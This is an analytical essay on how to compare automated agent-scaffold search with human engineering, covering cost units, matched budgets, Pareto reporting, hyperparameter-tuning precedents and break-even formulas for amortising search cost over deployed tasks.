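All five human ideas for reward hacking scored zero, so the agents passed them with their first acceptable method that scored above zero. The zero hours for that behaviour therefore don't measure how long the agents take to match a successful human idea. For social bias and power seeking, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. Excluding these three behaviours raises the average from 6.4 hours to 8.6 over the remaining four.

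Agent-hours are also an awkward unit of search cost. Chen and colleagues put an agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid the researchers, but the $4 covers only model calls, not the GPU that trained each candidate for about half an hour. In the weak-to-strong study, an agent-hour cost $22 with training included. The August study also counts time only from the team's first idea, after other agents have surveyed the literature. A rate per agent-hour would have the same omissions, so recording model calls and GPU time directly would be better.

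The published scores can make the difference in quality look larger than it is. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%, but the 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. According to the summary, the agents' best method is only 20% ahead of the best human one. Even that somewhat overstates the agents' lead, because their best method is the top scorer among roughly 150 noisy results.

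These numbers are hard to use as a rate mainly because the researchers couldn't iterate. They submitted an idea and other people implemented it, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and could adjust. The researchers might have done much better in their eight hours if they had seen a few test results. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

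### Equal scores in HARBOR

At first sight, *HARBOR* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) seems to provide what the other studies lack. It compares manual and automated tuning of an actual agent scaffold, using the same model and the same 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and both methods reach the same score.

The coding agent's scaffold has features that can be switched on or off, such as a cache for tool results and a memory that carries over between sessions. With all of these off, the agent passed 15 tasks. In each of four manual rounds, A to D, a "human-agent pair" chose two to four improvements from published work, built them and tested the result. Round B passed 17 tasks, round C 13 and round D 12. The automated method then searched over combinations of features, using a statistical model of earlier results to choose what to try next. The combination it chose had only two features on and passed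 17 tasks. The search used about 3.5 units, each meant to equal one run of all 89 tasks.

This result of 17 passes should be compared with the best manual result so far, which was also 17, because a team that had already tried B would keep using it. Sengupta and Wang instead emphasise that it is five more passes than round D. The later rounds failed for specific reasons. In round C, for example, the agent reviewed its own answers before submitting them, and its small model mostly turned passing answers into failing ones.

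A rate based on equal results would divide the hours spent reaching the manual result of 17 by 3.5, but the paper doesn't report those hours. If each round had taken 20 hours, an invented figure, rounds A and B would give 40 / 3.5, or about 11 hours per unit, and all four rounds would give about 23. A human-agent pair did the manual work, so some of it was already machine work, and the paper doesn't say how much.

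The amount of compute the search used is also less certain than it looks. A full run takes about two hours and 1.5 million tokens, so 3.5 units should mean roughly seven hours and 5 million tokens. But in a separate search that Sengupta and Wang describe in detail, 19 evaluations of eight tasks each used 9.8 units. That is only 152 task runs, fewer than two passes through the 89 tasks, so a unit in that search doesn't simply measure the number of tasks.

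More importantly, the search began with the log of the manual rounds, which already contained evidence about what worked and what didn't. The 3.5 units are therefore what the search needed to match 17 after people had already found a way to reach it. Without the log, the search might have needed far more, or might have settled on something worse. To make the two sides comparable, the search's total would have to include the human work behind the log.

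Finally, the scores are too noisy to establish a tie. Sengupta and Wang give a 90% interval of about three passes either way. The formula they cite gives nearly six at this pass rate, although repeated runs on the same tasks may vary less than the formula assumes. With either figure, a score of 17 can't be reliably distinguished from the untuned scaffold's 15. The noise also shows in the full set of automated choices, where the five configurations that got a complete test passed 17, 14, 15, 19 and 18 tasks, an average of 16.6. In the runs that passed 15 and 19, the selected features never did anything, so both runs were effectively tests of the untuned scaffold.

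More runs would help, but they also cost money. With an uncertainty of three passes per run, each scaffold would need about five full runs to bring the uncertainty in their difference down to two passes, the size of the gain over the untuned scaffold. Those ten runs would cost nearly three times the 3.5 units assumed for the search.

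## Matching budgets instead of converting

Converting engineer hours and compute into one unit requires data that few studies record. Researchers can avoid the conversion by giving every method a matched budget, such as 500 evaluation calls. They can also use two-unit reporting, which lists design hours and search compute separately beside each score. Under two-unit reporting, one scaffold counts as better than another only if it Pareto-dominates it, meaning it is at least as good on hours, compute and score, and strictly better on at least one of them.

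The table applies the rule to invented results, with the same units of compute as before.

| Case | Searched scaffold | Hand-made scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers test heavily | 6 hours, 12 units, 70% | 30 hours, 15 units, 70% | searched |
| Search does badly | 6 hours, 12 units, 66% | 5 hours, 4 units, 70% | hand-made |
| Equal budgets | 10 hours, 12 units, 74% | 10 hours, 12 units, 70% | searched |
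| Opening example | 6 hours, 12 units, 70% | 30 hours, 0 units, 70% | no verdict |
| Opening example, better search | 6 hours, 12 units, 74% | 30 hours, 0 units, 70% | no verdict |

In the opening example, the search took fewer hours but more compute, and raising its score to 74% doesn't change that.

Noise can also make it unclear whether a comparison has a winner. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* reports 0.545 for the searched scaffold and 0.518 for the stock one, a difference that just misses statistical significance. If the scores are treated as tied, the stock scaffold is the better choice because it needed no search, but if the gain is real, the comparison has no clear winner because the higher score required search.

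Some studies already report performance alongside a second quantity, usually deployment cost. *HarnessFlow* plots test score against cost per task, and no rival scaffold beats its own on both measures on any benchmark. Sengupta and Wang ask whether their search improves on the manual scaffold's pass rate within the same range of deployment cost. The same kind of chart would work for design hours and search cost.

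### Precedents from hyperparameter tuning

Machine learning researchers faced a version of this problem before anyone searched over scaffolds. Developers have to choose a model's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, because training doesn't set them. A new model can look better than an old one just because its developers tried more settings.

Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting a curve instead of a single score. The curve gives the best validation score a researcher should expect after n trials, where each trial trains the model with randomly chosen settings. They estimate it from trials already run:

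expected best of n = sum over scores v of v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

Here P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or lower, so the bracket is the probability that the best of n random draws is exactly v. If three trials scored 60, 70 and 80, the expected best score is 70 for one draw and 74.4 for two.

The best option often changed as the budget grew. On a sentiment classification task, logistic regression led for budgets of up to about ten trials, and a neural network led after that. In another test of three ways to represent words, the one that needed the least compute was best for budgets under two hours, and the one that needed the most was best at ten days. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), which re-examines the estimate, also warns that researchers with different tuning budgets can draw opposite conclusions about the same two models.

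Dodge and colleagues also explain that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more would not change the conclusion, but if the method with the larger budget wins, either the method or the budget could be responsible. This reasoning works for random trials, where extra attempts rarely hurt, but is less safe for scaffold search, because later edits can make a scaffold worse. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, two established search methods ended below the starting scaffold in half of 24 settings.

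The formula has a similar limit because it assumes independent trials, but engineers and meta-agents both learn from earlier attempts. Drawing the curve for either would take several complete runs from the same starting point.

Human effort was hard to account for in this literature too. Dodge and colleagues estimated that random search would need 18 days of GPU time to match the published score of one reading-comprehension model. They suspect that its developers relied on some combination of intuition and heavy tuning, neither of which they reported. They also doubt that there is a simple way to make such comparisons fair, because past experience helps people choose which settings to try and is hard to measure.

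AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, runs two contests with different tuning rules. Under the external-tuning rules, entrants supply a set of possible settings, and the organisers try several on each task and keep the best. Under the self-tuning rules, the organisers run no such trials, so the algorithm has to adapt by itself, and any time it spends doing so counts in its score. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) compares the first contest to tuning with limited parallel resources and the second to fully automated tuning on one machine.

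AlgoPerf puts externally tuned and self-tuning algorithms on separate leaderboards, so it doesn't have to rank one kind against the other, but it still has to set time limits. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) gave self-tuning entries three times the runtime to make up for the lack of outside tuning. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* that the allowance is now 1.5 times.

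Even the self-tuning contest doesn't count people's work. Each entry must use one configuration for all nine tasks, but entrants can spend as long as they like finding it beforehand. The runner-up among the 13 entries in the 2026 results was in effect AdamW, a standard algorithm, which Kasimbeg and colleagues describe as simply very well tuned, and its score doesn't include the time spent tuning it.

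### Scaffold search against repeated attempts

Wang and colleagues compared scaffold search with repeated sampling on matched budgets. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method began with the same minimal scaffold, which gives the model only a command line. Each method could make five attempts per task, or 445 task runs per model, and the published scores average two repetitions.

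Parallel sampling makes the five attempts independently and picks one answer. In sequential refinement, the model sees a summary of its previous attempt before trying again. In harness evolution, which is the scaffold search, a meta-agent revises one scaffold for all tasks after each round of attempts. The study also includes harness scaling, in which the meta-agent revises a separate scaffold for each task.

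The table gives average scores in percent. In the runs with unit tests, each method received feedback on whether an attempt had solved the task. Pass@1 is the score for one final answer, and pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

| Method | No unit tests, pass@1 | Unit tests, pass@1 | Unit tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | not given |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
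| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without unit tests, GPT-5.4 accounts for most of the gap between harness evolution and parallel sampling. Evolution lowered its score from 75.3 to 69.7, while parallel sampling raised it to 79.2. For the other two models, evolution scored higher than a single attempt but lower than parallel sampling.

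The 12-point gap with unit tests (82.0 against 69.7) is harder to interpret because parallel sampling could return any of its five answers that passed the tests, whereas the evolved scaffold's 69.7 is for one attempt. When any success in five attempts counts for both methods, parallel sampling's lead shrinks to three points (82.0 against 79.0).

An agent working on a new task often has no unit tests to help it choose an answer, so the results without tests are probably the better guide to ordinary use. Parallel sampling also needs five attempts on every new task, while an evolved scaffold can use only one. But the evolved scaffolds scored no higher than the original on tasks kept out of the search, so needing fewer attempts is not a reason to prefer evolution.

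A larger budget didn't rescue it. With ten attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 and no unit tests, harness evolution scored 71.9 and parallel sampling 73.6.

### The opposite result on games

Wang and colleagues got their better results on long games from harness scaling, in which the agent adapted its scaffold to each game. They compared harness scaling only with sequential refinement.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover. Its score rewards finishing levels and using few actions. On the 25 public games, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game, harness scaling raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, a gain of about 80% in both cases.

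Much of the improvement came from tools that the agents wrote for themselves. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had trouble comparing small symbols visually. When it could change only its memory notes, it got stuck on the second of six levels and stopped after 1,415 actions. It finished the game in 256 actions when it could also write code to read the pixels.

In the five EdgeBench games, the agent writes a program that plays the game and improves it over 12 hours. Harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, an average gain of 11%. The score was lower with harness scaling in three of the ten pairings of model and game.

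The GPT-5.4 result also depends on the time limit. Averaging the published scores over the five games gives this:

| Time allowed | Sequential refinement | Harness scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 41.0 | 32.8 |
| 4 hours | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| 12 hours | 45.9 | 49.8 |

A study that stopped after two hours would have recommended sequential refinement. Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal. Such reversals are a good reason to publish the whole curve.

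The game results don't simply overturn the Terminal-Bench result, because the game experiments use a different search method and better starting scaffolds. They also leave out parallel sampling, which was the strongest simple alternative on Terminal-Bench when no unit tests were available.

### Equal in which unit?

Two methods that make the same number of attempts can cost very different amounts. *AutoLab* (2026) found that the cost of one attempt by the same model varied more than fivefold between scaffolds. Search iterations aren't directly comparable across methods either. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* treats ten iterations of one search method as roughly equal in compute to twenty of ADAS, because each of the ten includes several experiments.

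Wang and colleagues don't count scaffold editing toward their Terminal-Bench budget. They reason that it would add little and that including it would only strengthen their conclusion. That is fair when the search loses, but when it wins, it has used resources beyond the budget that its rival didn't. The 12-hour limit on EdgeBench does include editing time. The limit on ARC-AGI-3 covers only moves in the game, so agents could write and run tools without using up any of it. They read, wrote or ran parts of their scaffolds 169 times per game with Claude Opus 4.8 and 260 times with GPT-5.6 Terra. The 80% gain is therefore at equal moves, and the gain at equal compute could be smaller.

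*TTHE* (2026) has the same gap in its accounting but a very different result. On BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, the starting scaffold scored 12%. Ten attempts with a vote raised this to 16%, and a scaffold search with a nominal ten runs reached 50%. The ten runs don't include the work of proposing and judging candidates, so the budgets weren't equal. I doubt this explains the 34-point lead, given how little voting gained from its extra attempts.

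Leaving out the meta-agent's cost may often be a small error, though how small will depend on the search. *AutoSaddler* (2026) warns that task runs alone don't capture the cost of a search, but finds that evaluating scaffolds costs considerably more than diagnosing failures and proposing changes.

One remedy is to cap several resources at once. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of evaluation requests, the number of times a search can run through the tasks, and the tokens that the agent under test can use. It records the meta-agent's own tokens but doesn't cap them.

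Having several caps also shows which one matters. The median search used 8 evaluation requests but 82% of the task runs it was allowed. A request can cover one task or many, so matching requests alone would have controlled very little.

### A trial that matches engineers too

All these budgets cover only machine use. The hours engineers spent building a starting scaffold don't affect a comparison between two methods that both start from it, but they matter when the question is whether search can replace engineers.

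The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much unreported design effort can contribute. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 4.6 with Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding scaffold, and 21.1 with a simplified version of VISTA, a scaffold designed for visual games. Harness scaling then raised the score to 38.2. VISTA's design therefore added 16.5 points and the search added another 17.1, but Wang and colleagues limit and report only the effort behind the search. With Claude Opus 4.8, simplified VISTA did no better than the general-purpose scaffold, so the same design hours may have contributed much less.

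*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts human and machine designs on the same leaderboard. Nine models each tried to improve a basic scaffold within limits on iterations, time and steps. On 448 held-out tasks, the basic scaffold scored 29.7, the best one found by search 46.3 and a human-engineered one 47.5. The leaderboard doesn't list the hours spent on the human design. The human design's 1.2-point lead could have taken an afternoon or several months, a difference that matters greatly to a team deciding whether to use search.

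A matched-effort trial would put engineers under the same limits as the search:

1. As in the equal-result method, both sides share a starting scaffold, model and development tasks. They also get the same feedback.
2. Both have the same allowance of evaluation calls and tokens for testing candidates.
3. The engineers log their design hours, and so do the people who set up the search. The trial also records the meta-agent's tokens and those of any AI assistant the engineers use.
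4. Each side submits one scaffold, and the organisers score it on held-out tasks.
5. Several engineers and several independent searches repeat the process, with more than one size of allowance.

Ursekar and colleagues have already built much of what a matched-budget comparison needs. Their benchmark accepts any system that edits the starting scaffold, stays within the budget and submits a final candidate. An engineer could meet those conditions, but their published experiments cover only AI systems.

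The size of the allowance could favour one side. A search can make up for weak ideas by testing many of them when evaluation takes few resources, but when it takes many, an engineer who can work out the cause of a failure from a few logs has a better chance. Each side should also decide how to divide its calls between exploring designs and choosing the final one. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) found that these two uses need different amounts of evaluation, and that a search can stay productive with sparse feedback along the way.

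This design is attractive mainly because the largest machine cost would be roughly equal on both sides. That leaves the engineers' hours to compare with the meta-agent's tokens and the set-up hours. Suppose the engineers take 20 hours, while the search takes 6 hours of set-up and $100 of meta-agent tokens. If the scaffolds score the same, the search is cheaper at any wage above about $7 an hour, so no one would need an accurate exchange rate to tell which side is cheaper.

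A brief literature search turned up no study that gave engineers and a scaffold search the same evaluation budget and logged the engineers' hours, though one may exist. The August 2026 study of automated safety researchers comes fairly close, but its human participants couldn't test and revise their ideas. Sengupta and Wang report no hours. Logging hours accurately is also difficult, particularly when engineers bring years of experience with similar agents.

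### The choice left to the funder

One objection is that a funder can't act on a comparison without a verdict. Someone with $22,000 has to decide whether to pay for an engineer or a search, and any decision implies an exchange rate between engineer hours and compute.

The researchers don't have to choose an exchange rate for everyone. In the opening example, they can report that the search saved 24 engineer hours and used 12 units of compute. A funder with free computing credits and no salary budget will probably take that trade, while one whose engineers are between projects may not. Each funder only needs to know whether a unit of compute is worth more or less to it than two engineer hours.

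The funder still has to do the conversion, and may do it badly if they know little about either cost. I think this is a reason for researchers to add a worked example at current prices, while still listing the hours and compute separately.

The reply depends on researchers publishing both quantities, and the record from hyperparameter tuning isn't encouraging. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty language-processing papers from 2018, and only 10% gave the number of tuning trials.

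## Spreading a one-time search cost over many tasks

The comparisons so far cover only the cost of building the scaffold, but a team pays for a search once and can then use the resulting scaffold on as many tasks as it likes. A $60 search adds $6 to the cost of each task if the scaffold handles ten tasks, and less than a cent if it handles 10,000. Spreading a one-time cost over later use is called amortisation. Over enough tasks, a search that looks expensive compared with an afternoon of an engineer's time can become a trivial part of the agent's total cost.

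Search compute and engineers' design hours are both one-time costs, so spreading them over many tasks doesn't by itself favour search. With enough tasks, both become small relative to the deployment cost, and the choice between two scaffolds depends almost entirely on how often each succeeds and what each costs to run.

### Fixed and variable cost

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent's total cost into fixed and variable costs. Fixed costs are the one-time expenses of optimising the agent's prompt and other settings for a task. Variable costs recur with every run and depend on the number of tokens. A team can sometimes reduce variable costs by spending more on fixed costs.

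Kapoor and colleagues tested DSPy on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. DSPy's default methods put up to eight worked examples into each prompt, and those tokens add to the cost of every question. Kapoor and colleagues instead ran a joint search for settings that kept accuracy high and the examples short. In the table, success means the agent retrieved every article it needed.

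| Model and method | Fixed cost | Variable cost per 100 questions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, default examples | $0.029 | $0.384 | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5, joint search | $2.714 | $0.174 | 50.9% |
| Llama-3-70B, default examples | $0.028 | $0.661 | 62.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, joint search | $3.844 | $0.374 | 60.1% |

With GPT-3.5, the joint search costs about $2.69 more at the start and saves about a fifth of a cent per question, so it pays for itself after 1,275 questions, compared with 1,332 for Llama. Over a million questions, the GPT-3.5 agent would cost $1,740 to run, which makes the $2.71 search negligible. Kapoor and colleagues expect this pattern in large deployments, where an agent might run millions of times.

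The number of questions needed to recover the search cost depends heavily on the alternative. DSPy also has a random-search mode, with a fixed cost of $2.70 with GPT-3.5 and $4.82 with Llama. Compared with that mode, the joint search pays for itself after about nine questions with GPT-3.5 and immediately with Llama. All of these methods are automated, so the experiment doesn't show how many questions it would take for the search to pay for itself compared with an engineer writing the prompt.

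### Fifteen thousand questions, or never

Kapoor and colleagues calculate payback by comparing total bills, which works when success rates are close. When the rates differ, a common measure is the cost per correct answer. *Efficient Agents* (2025) uses a version called cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. An agent that costs 4 cents per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 6.7 cents.

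El and colleagues add the design bill. If C0 is the cost of the search and c is the deployment cost per question, the total after n questions is

total cost = C0 + n × c

C0 covers the meta-agent's proposals and the evaluation of every candidate. El and colleagues ran searches on four datasets, and each search produced 30 new agents. They tried three versions of the search, which showed the meta-agent every earlier design (cumulative), only the seven hand-made starting designs (parallel), or the seven best designs so far (evolutionary). The table gives test scores, averaged over three runs, for the agents that did best on the development questions.

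| Dataset | Hand-made | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (multilingual maths) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |

Only two of the twelve combinations, the parallel searches on DROP and MMLU, became cheaper per correct answer than the best hand-made agent, and each took about 15,000 questions to do so. In the other ten, the searched agent would stay more expensive at any volume.

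Search produced its largest gains on maths, so the failure to break even there is probably due to deployment cost. The searched agents generally cost more to run than the hand-made ones, and the cumulative searches produced the most expensive agents. On maths, the parallel search raised the score by about 35% in relative terms. If the searched agent never breaks even, its cost per question must have risen by roughly that much or more. On MMLU the score rose by only 8%, so the running cost there must have risen by even less.

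The 15,000 figure is also quite uncertain. The DROP score with parallel context has a spread of 7.8 points across the three runs, as large as its average gain over the hand-made agent.

El and colleagues assign the hand-made agents a design cost of zero. That figure is debatable for a published design, but it greatly affects the break-even volume.

### The break-even formula

Let K be the cost of human design. Write p for the success rate and c for the deployment cost per task, with h marking the human design and m the searched one. After n tasks, the costs per correct answer are

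searched = (C0 + n × c_m) / (n × p_m)

hand-made = (K + n × c_h) / (n × p_h)

The searched scaffold is cheaper when the first expression is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by n × p_m × p_h and collecting the terms that contain n gives

C0 × p_h − K × p_m < n × (c_h × p_m − c_m × p_h)

The two sides are equal at the break-even volume:

n* = (C0 × p_h − K × p_m) / (c_h × p_m − c_m × p_h)

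The denominator is positive if the searched scaffold costs less to run per correct answer than the human-designed one (c_m / p_m < c_h / p_h). The numerator is positive if the search cost more than the human design after dividing each by its success rate (C0 / p_m > K / p_h).

| Numerator | Denominator | Cheaper per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | hand-made up to n*, then searched |
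| negative | positive | searched from the first task |
| positive | negative | hand-made at every volume |
| negative | negative | searched up to n*, then hand-made |

When K is zero, the numerator is always positive, so a searched scaffold can be the better choice only in the long run. The last row describes a cheap search that produces a scaffold that is expensive to run. That might suit a short job, but the hand-made design becomes the better choice if the job goes on long enough.

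The numbers in this example are invented, and were chosen to give El and colleagues' 15,000 when human design is free. Suppose the search costs $60 and both scaffolds cost $0.04 per task. The hand-made scaffold succeeds on 60% of tasks and the searched one on 66%. The denominator is then 0.04 × 0.66 − 0.04 × 0.60 = 0.0024.

| Human design cost K | Numerator | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 36 | 15,000 tasks |
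| $50 | 36 − 33 = 3 | 1,250 tasks |
| $100 | 36 − 66 = −30 | none: searched is cheaper from the first task |

The numerator reaches zero when K is about $55, or about half an hour of design at the rough developer cost of $104 an hour worked out earlier. If an engineer spent longer than that on the hand-made scaffold, the scaffold has already cost more, relative to its success rate, than the search.

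The same rule must apply to people's work on the search. Six hours of set-up at $104 an hour would raise C0 from $60 to $684. Even with K at $100, the break-even volume would then be 143,500 tasks.

Small changes in the denominator matter as much. With K at zero, raising the searched scaffold's deployment cost from 4 cents to 4.2 doubles the break-even volume from 15,000 to 30,000. At 4.4 cents there is no break-even, because both scaffolds cost 6.7 cents per correct answer to run. If the deployment cost stays at 4 cents but the searched scaffold's true success rate is 62% instead of 66%, the break-even volume triples to 45,000. A test of 200 questions, the size El and colleagues used for three of their datasets, can't rule out a 62% rate, since a score of 66% has a standard error of more than three points.

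### What a correct answer is worth

Cost per correct answer counts a failed attempt as a few wasted cents. This makes sense if the user can recognise a wrong answer and cheaply try again. El and colleagues therefore say their analysis best suits domains with strong verifiers, meaning reliable ways to check an answer. Retries must also be able to succeed. If a scaffold fails the same questions every time, paying 6.7 cents again won't produce correct answers.

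A team with a fixed list of tasks may prefer to put a value v on each correct answer. The searched scaffold is then the better choice when

n × [v × (p_m − p_h) − (c_m − c_h)] > C0 − K

Suppose that in the invented example a correct answer is worth $1 and K is zero. The search then pays for itself after 60 / 0.06 = 1,000 tasks instead of 15,000. If the searched scaffold costs 4.4 cents per task, the search breaks even after 1,071 tasks, although under the first measure it never would.

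The two measures agree when v is 6.7 cents, the hand-made scaffold's running cost per correct answer. Using cost per correct answer therefore means valuing each extra correct answer at only what it would cost to get another from the existing scaffold. That is reasonable for a supply of interchangeable, checkable questions, but much less so for a company's invoices, where each one has to be right. El and colleagues' result for maths doesn't show that a 13-point gain is worthless to such a company.

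### When search lets a cheaper model do the work

The break-even volume can be far below 15,000 if the search lets a team replace an expensive model. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* reports that a $20 search pays for itself after 13 agent runs on average. The search adapts the scaffold so that a small model can replace Gemini 3.1 Pro on routine business tasks, such as checking budget requests. The original agent costs an average of $1.735 per task, compared with $0.071 for the small model Gemma 4 with a searched scaffold.

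Results vary widely around the average. The Gemma version recovers $20 after about four tasks on stock alerts, where the original agent costs $5.79 per task, but takes 99 tasks on budget approvals, where the original costs 22 cents per task.

The experiment also ran three searches for each pairing of task and model and kept the best result, so the full cost was $60. The small agent is also less accurate, at 80.2% against 89.7%. With these averages and no design cost for the original agent, the formula still gives a break-even volume of only about 41 tasks.

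However, most of this saving comes from the cheaper model. With its original scaffold, Gemma costs $0.043 per task and succeeds 31.4% of the time. Compared with that agent, the $60 search breaks even after about 1,500 tasks. The figure of 41 is relevant to a company deciding whether to replace its Gemini agent, while 1,500 is a better measure of what the search adds once the company has chosen Gemma. Both figures are rough because they average over seven different tasks, and neither compares the search with an engineer tuning Gemma's scaffold by hand.

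### Search bills in a research paper

Most experiments end long before a search could recover its cost. *MESH-Harness* (Shang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), for example, divides a scaffold into five or seven parts, such as retrieval and error recovery, and starts with ten versions of each. A statistical model predicts which combinations will work well, the system tests one, and a meta-agent reads the failures and writes new versions of some parts. Each search evaluates 40 complete scaffolds.

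Searching and testing cost $166.61 across text tasks, maths, programming and simulated science experiments. The final tests cost $1.98, and the search made up the other 98.8%. The search share was 98.2% for Meta-Harness, the rival search method in the comparison.

These percentages mainly reflect the size of the tests, because the search's share of the total cost falls as the scaffold gets more use. A user would have to repeat the whole test workload 83 times before spending as much on running the MESH-Harness scaffolds as on finding them. After 1,000 repetitions, the search would be less than 8% of the total cost.

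MESH-Harness cost less than Meta-Harness to search and to run in all four areas, and its overall scores were higher, so no break-even calculation is needed between these two search methods. A cost comparison with hand-made scaffolds would need their running costs, which the paper doesn't list. MESH-Harness scored higher than the hand-made scaffold on both programming (77.0 vs. 71.0) and the science experiments (58.1 vs. 55.5).

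Meta-Harness started from that same hand-made science scaffold but ended with a lower score, 53.1. Using the new scaffold on more tasks can't recover the cost of a search like that unless the scaffold is also cheaper to run.

Shang and colleagues then tested whether the text scaffolds could be reused with other models. They kept the scaffolds fixed and changed only the model that ran them:

| Model running the scaffold | Meta-Harness score | MESH-Harness score |
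|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (used in the search) | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 49.2 | 53.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.6 | 59.9 |

MESH-Harness kept a lead of more than four points with every model, which supports spreading the cost of one search over several models. It also suggests that a team could save money on the search by running the many evaluation calls with a cheap model and then deploying the scaffold with an expensive one. Running the MESH-Harness text scaffold costs about 41 times as much with Sonnet 5 as with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

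However, both columns contain searched scaffolds, so they don't show whether search keeps its advantage over hand design when the model changes. Shang and colleagues also didn't run a fresh search for each new model, which might have found a better scaffold. They tested the new models on the same text tasks, so the results don't cover new kinds of work.

The result of an old search can also serve as the starting point for a new one. Shang and colleagues took the text scaffold that Meta-Harness had found and raised its score from 50.6 to 54.4 with 20 further evaluations. A full MESH-Harness search reached 56.3 but used twice as many new evaluations.

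### Reusing design patterns

A team that needs a scaffold for a different task may also be able to reuse what it learned from earlier searches. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* that searches with AFlow tend to arrive at similar designs. For maths, the scaffold usually generates several solutions, takes a vote and extracts the answer. For programming, it writes code, runs tests and repairs what fails.

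Their system, SWIFT, uses these patterns to write a new scaffold without searching:

1. For each earlier benchmark, a language model compares the best scaffold with ones that did badly. It writes general design rules, along with rules about output format, because some scaffolds solve the problem but return the answer in a form that the grader can't read.
2. For a new benchmark, a model receives a short task description, these rules, a library of building blocks and the best scaffolds from other benchmarks. The researchers withhold all search data from the target benchmark.
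3. The model writes a complete scaffold in one pass.

SWIFT took about eight seconds and $0.004 to produce a scaffold for MATH, a set of competition problems. An AFlow search took 184 minutes and cost $22.50, more than 5,000 times as much. SWIFT's scaffold scored 55.1% and AFlow's 51.3%, though AFlow's score comes from an earlier paper rather than a new run. The two scaffolds cost about the same to run on the test problems ($1.73 for SWIFT's and $1.66 for AFlow's), so the saving came entirely from designing the scaffold.

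The structure of the example scaffolds seems to matter more than their wording. When Du and colleagues replaced the names of the building blocks with random strings, the average score on four benchmarks fell only from 82.0 to 77.1.

The $0.004 is a marginal cost that excludes the earlier searches whose records SWIFT needs. Du and colleagues argue that those searches were already worthwhile for their own benchmarks, so they count the records as free. They also make a stricter calculation that includes five earlier searches at $22.50 each, or $112.50 in total. SWIFT then breaks even after about five new tasks, which follows almost directly from the assumptions because each new task avoids one search. A "task" here is a whole benchmark with dozens or hundreds of problems, whereas El and colleagues' figure of 15,000 counts single questions.

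Du and colleagues applied SWIFT to nine benchmarks, which they consider well past break-even. That seems generous, because four of the nine had already been through their own searches, which supplied part of SWIFT's material. Only the other five could have avoided a search, so under the strict accounting the experiment roughly broke even. A company with fifty new tasks would be well past break-even if the patterns transfer.

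Engineers reuse patterns as well. Voting over several solutions and repairing code after a failed test are standard techniques, and someone who has built nine scaffolds probably needs much less time for the tenth. SWIFT's marginal cost should therefore be compared with the engineer's time for one more scaffold, not for the first. SWIFT's design cost would still be far lower, because $0.004 buys about a seventh of a second of an engineer's time at $104 an hour, but it is harder to compare the scaffolds they produce.

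### An earlier dispute about one-time cost

Machine learning researchers had a similar argument about neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good neural network structure. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that the search that produced the Evolved Transformer, a language-processing network, emitted about 626,000 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide. This was roughly five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including its fuel. Later writers often quoted the figure as if it were the emissions from training one ordinary model.

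In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) replied that they estimated the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times less than Strubell and colleagues' estimate. The search had tested its candidates on a smaller task than Strubell and colleagues assumed, and it had run on more efficient hardware in a more efficient data centre. David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le worked on both the original search and the reply, so they had better information than outsiders but also a reason to defend the work.

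The reply also argued that search compute is amortised, because researchers generally run an architecture search once for a given problem area and set of possible designs, not every time they train a model. Anyone who trains the resulting network later can benefit without repeating the search.

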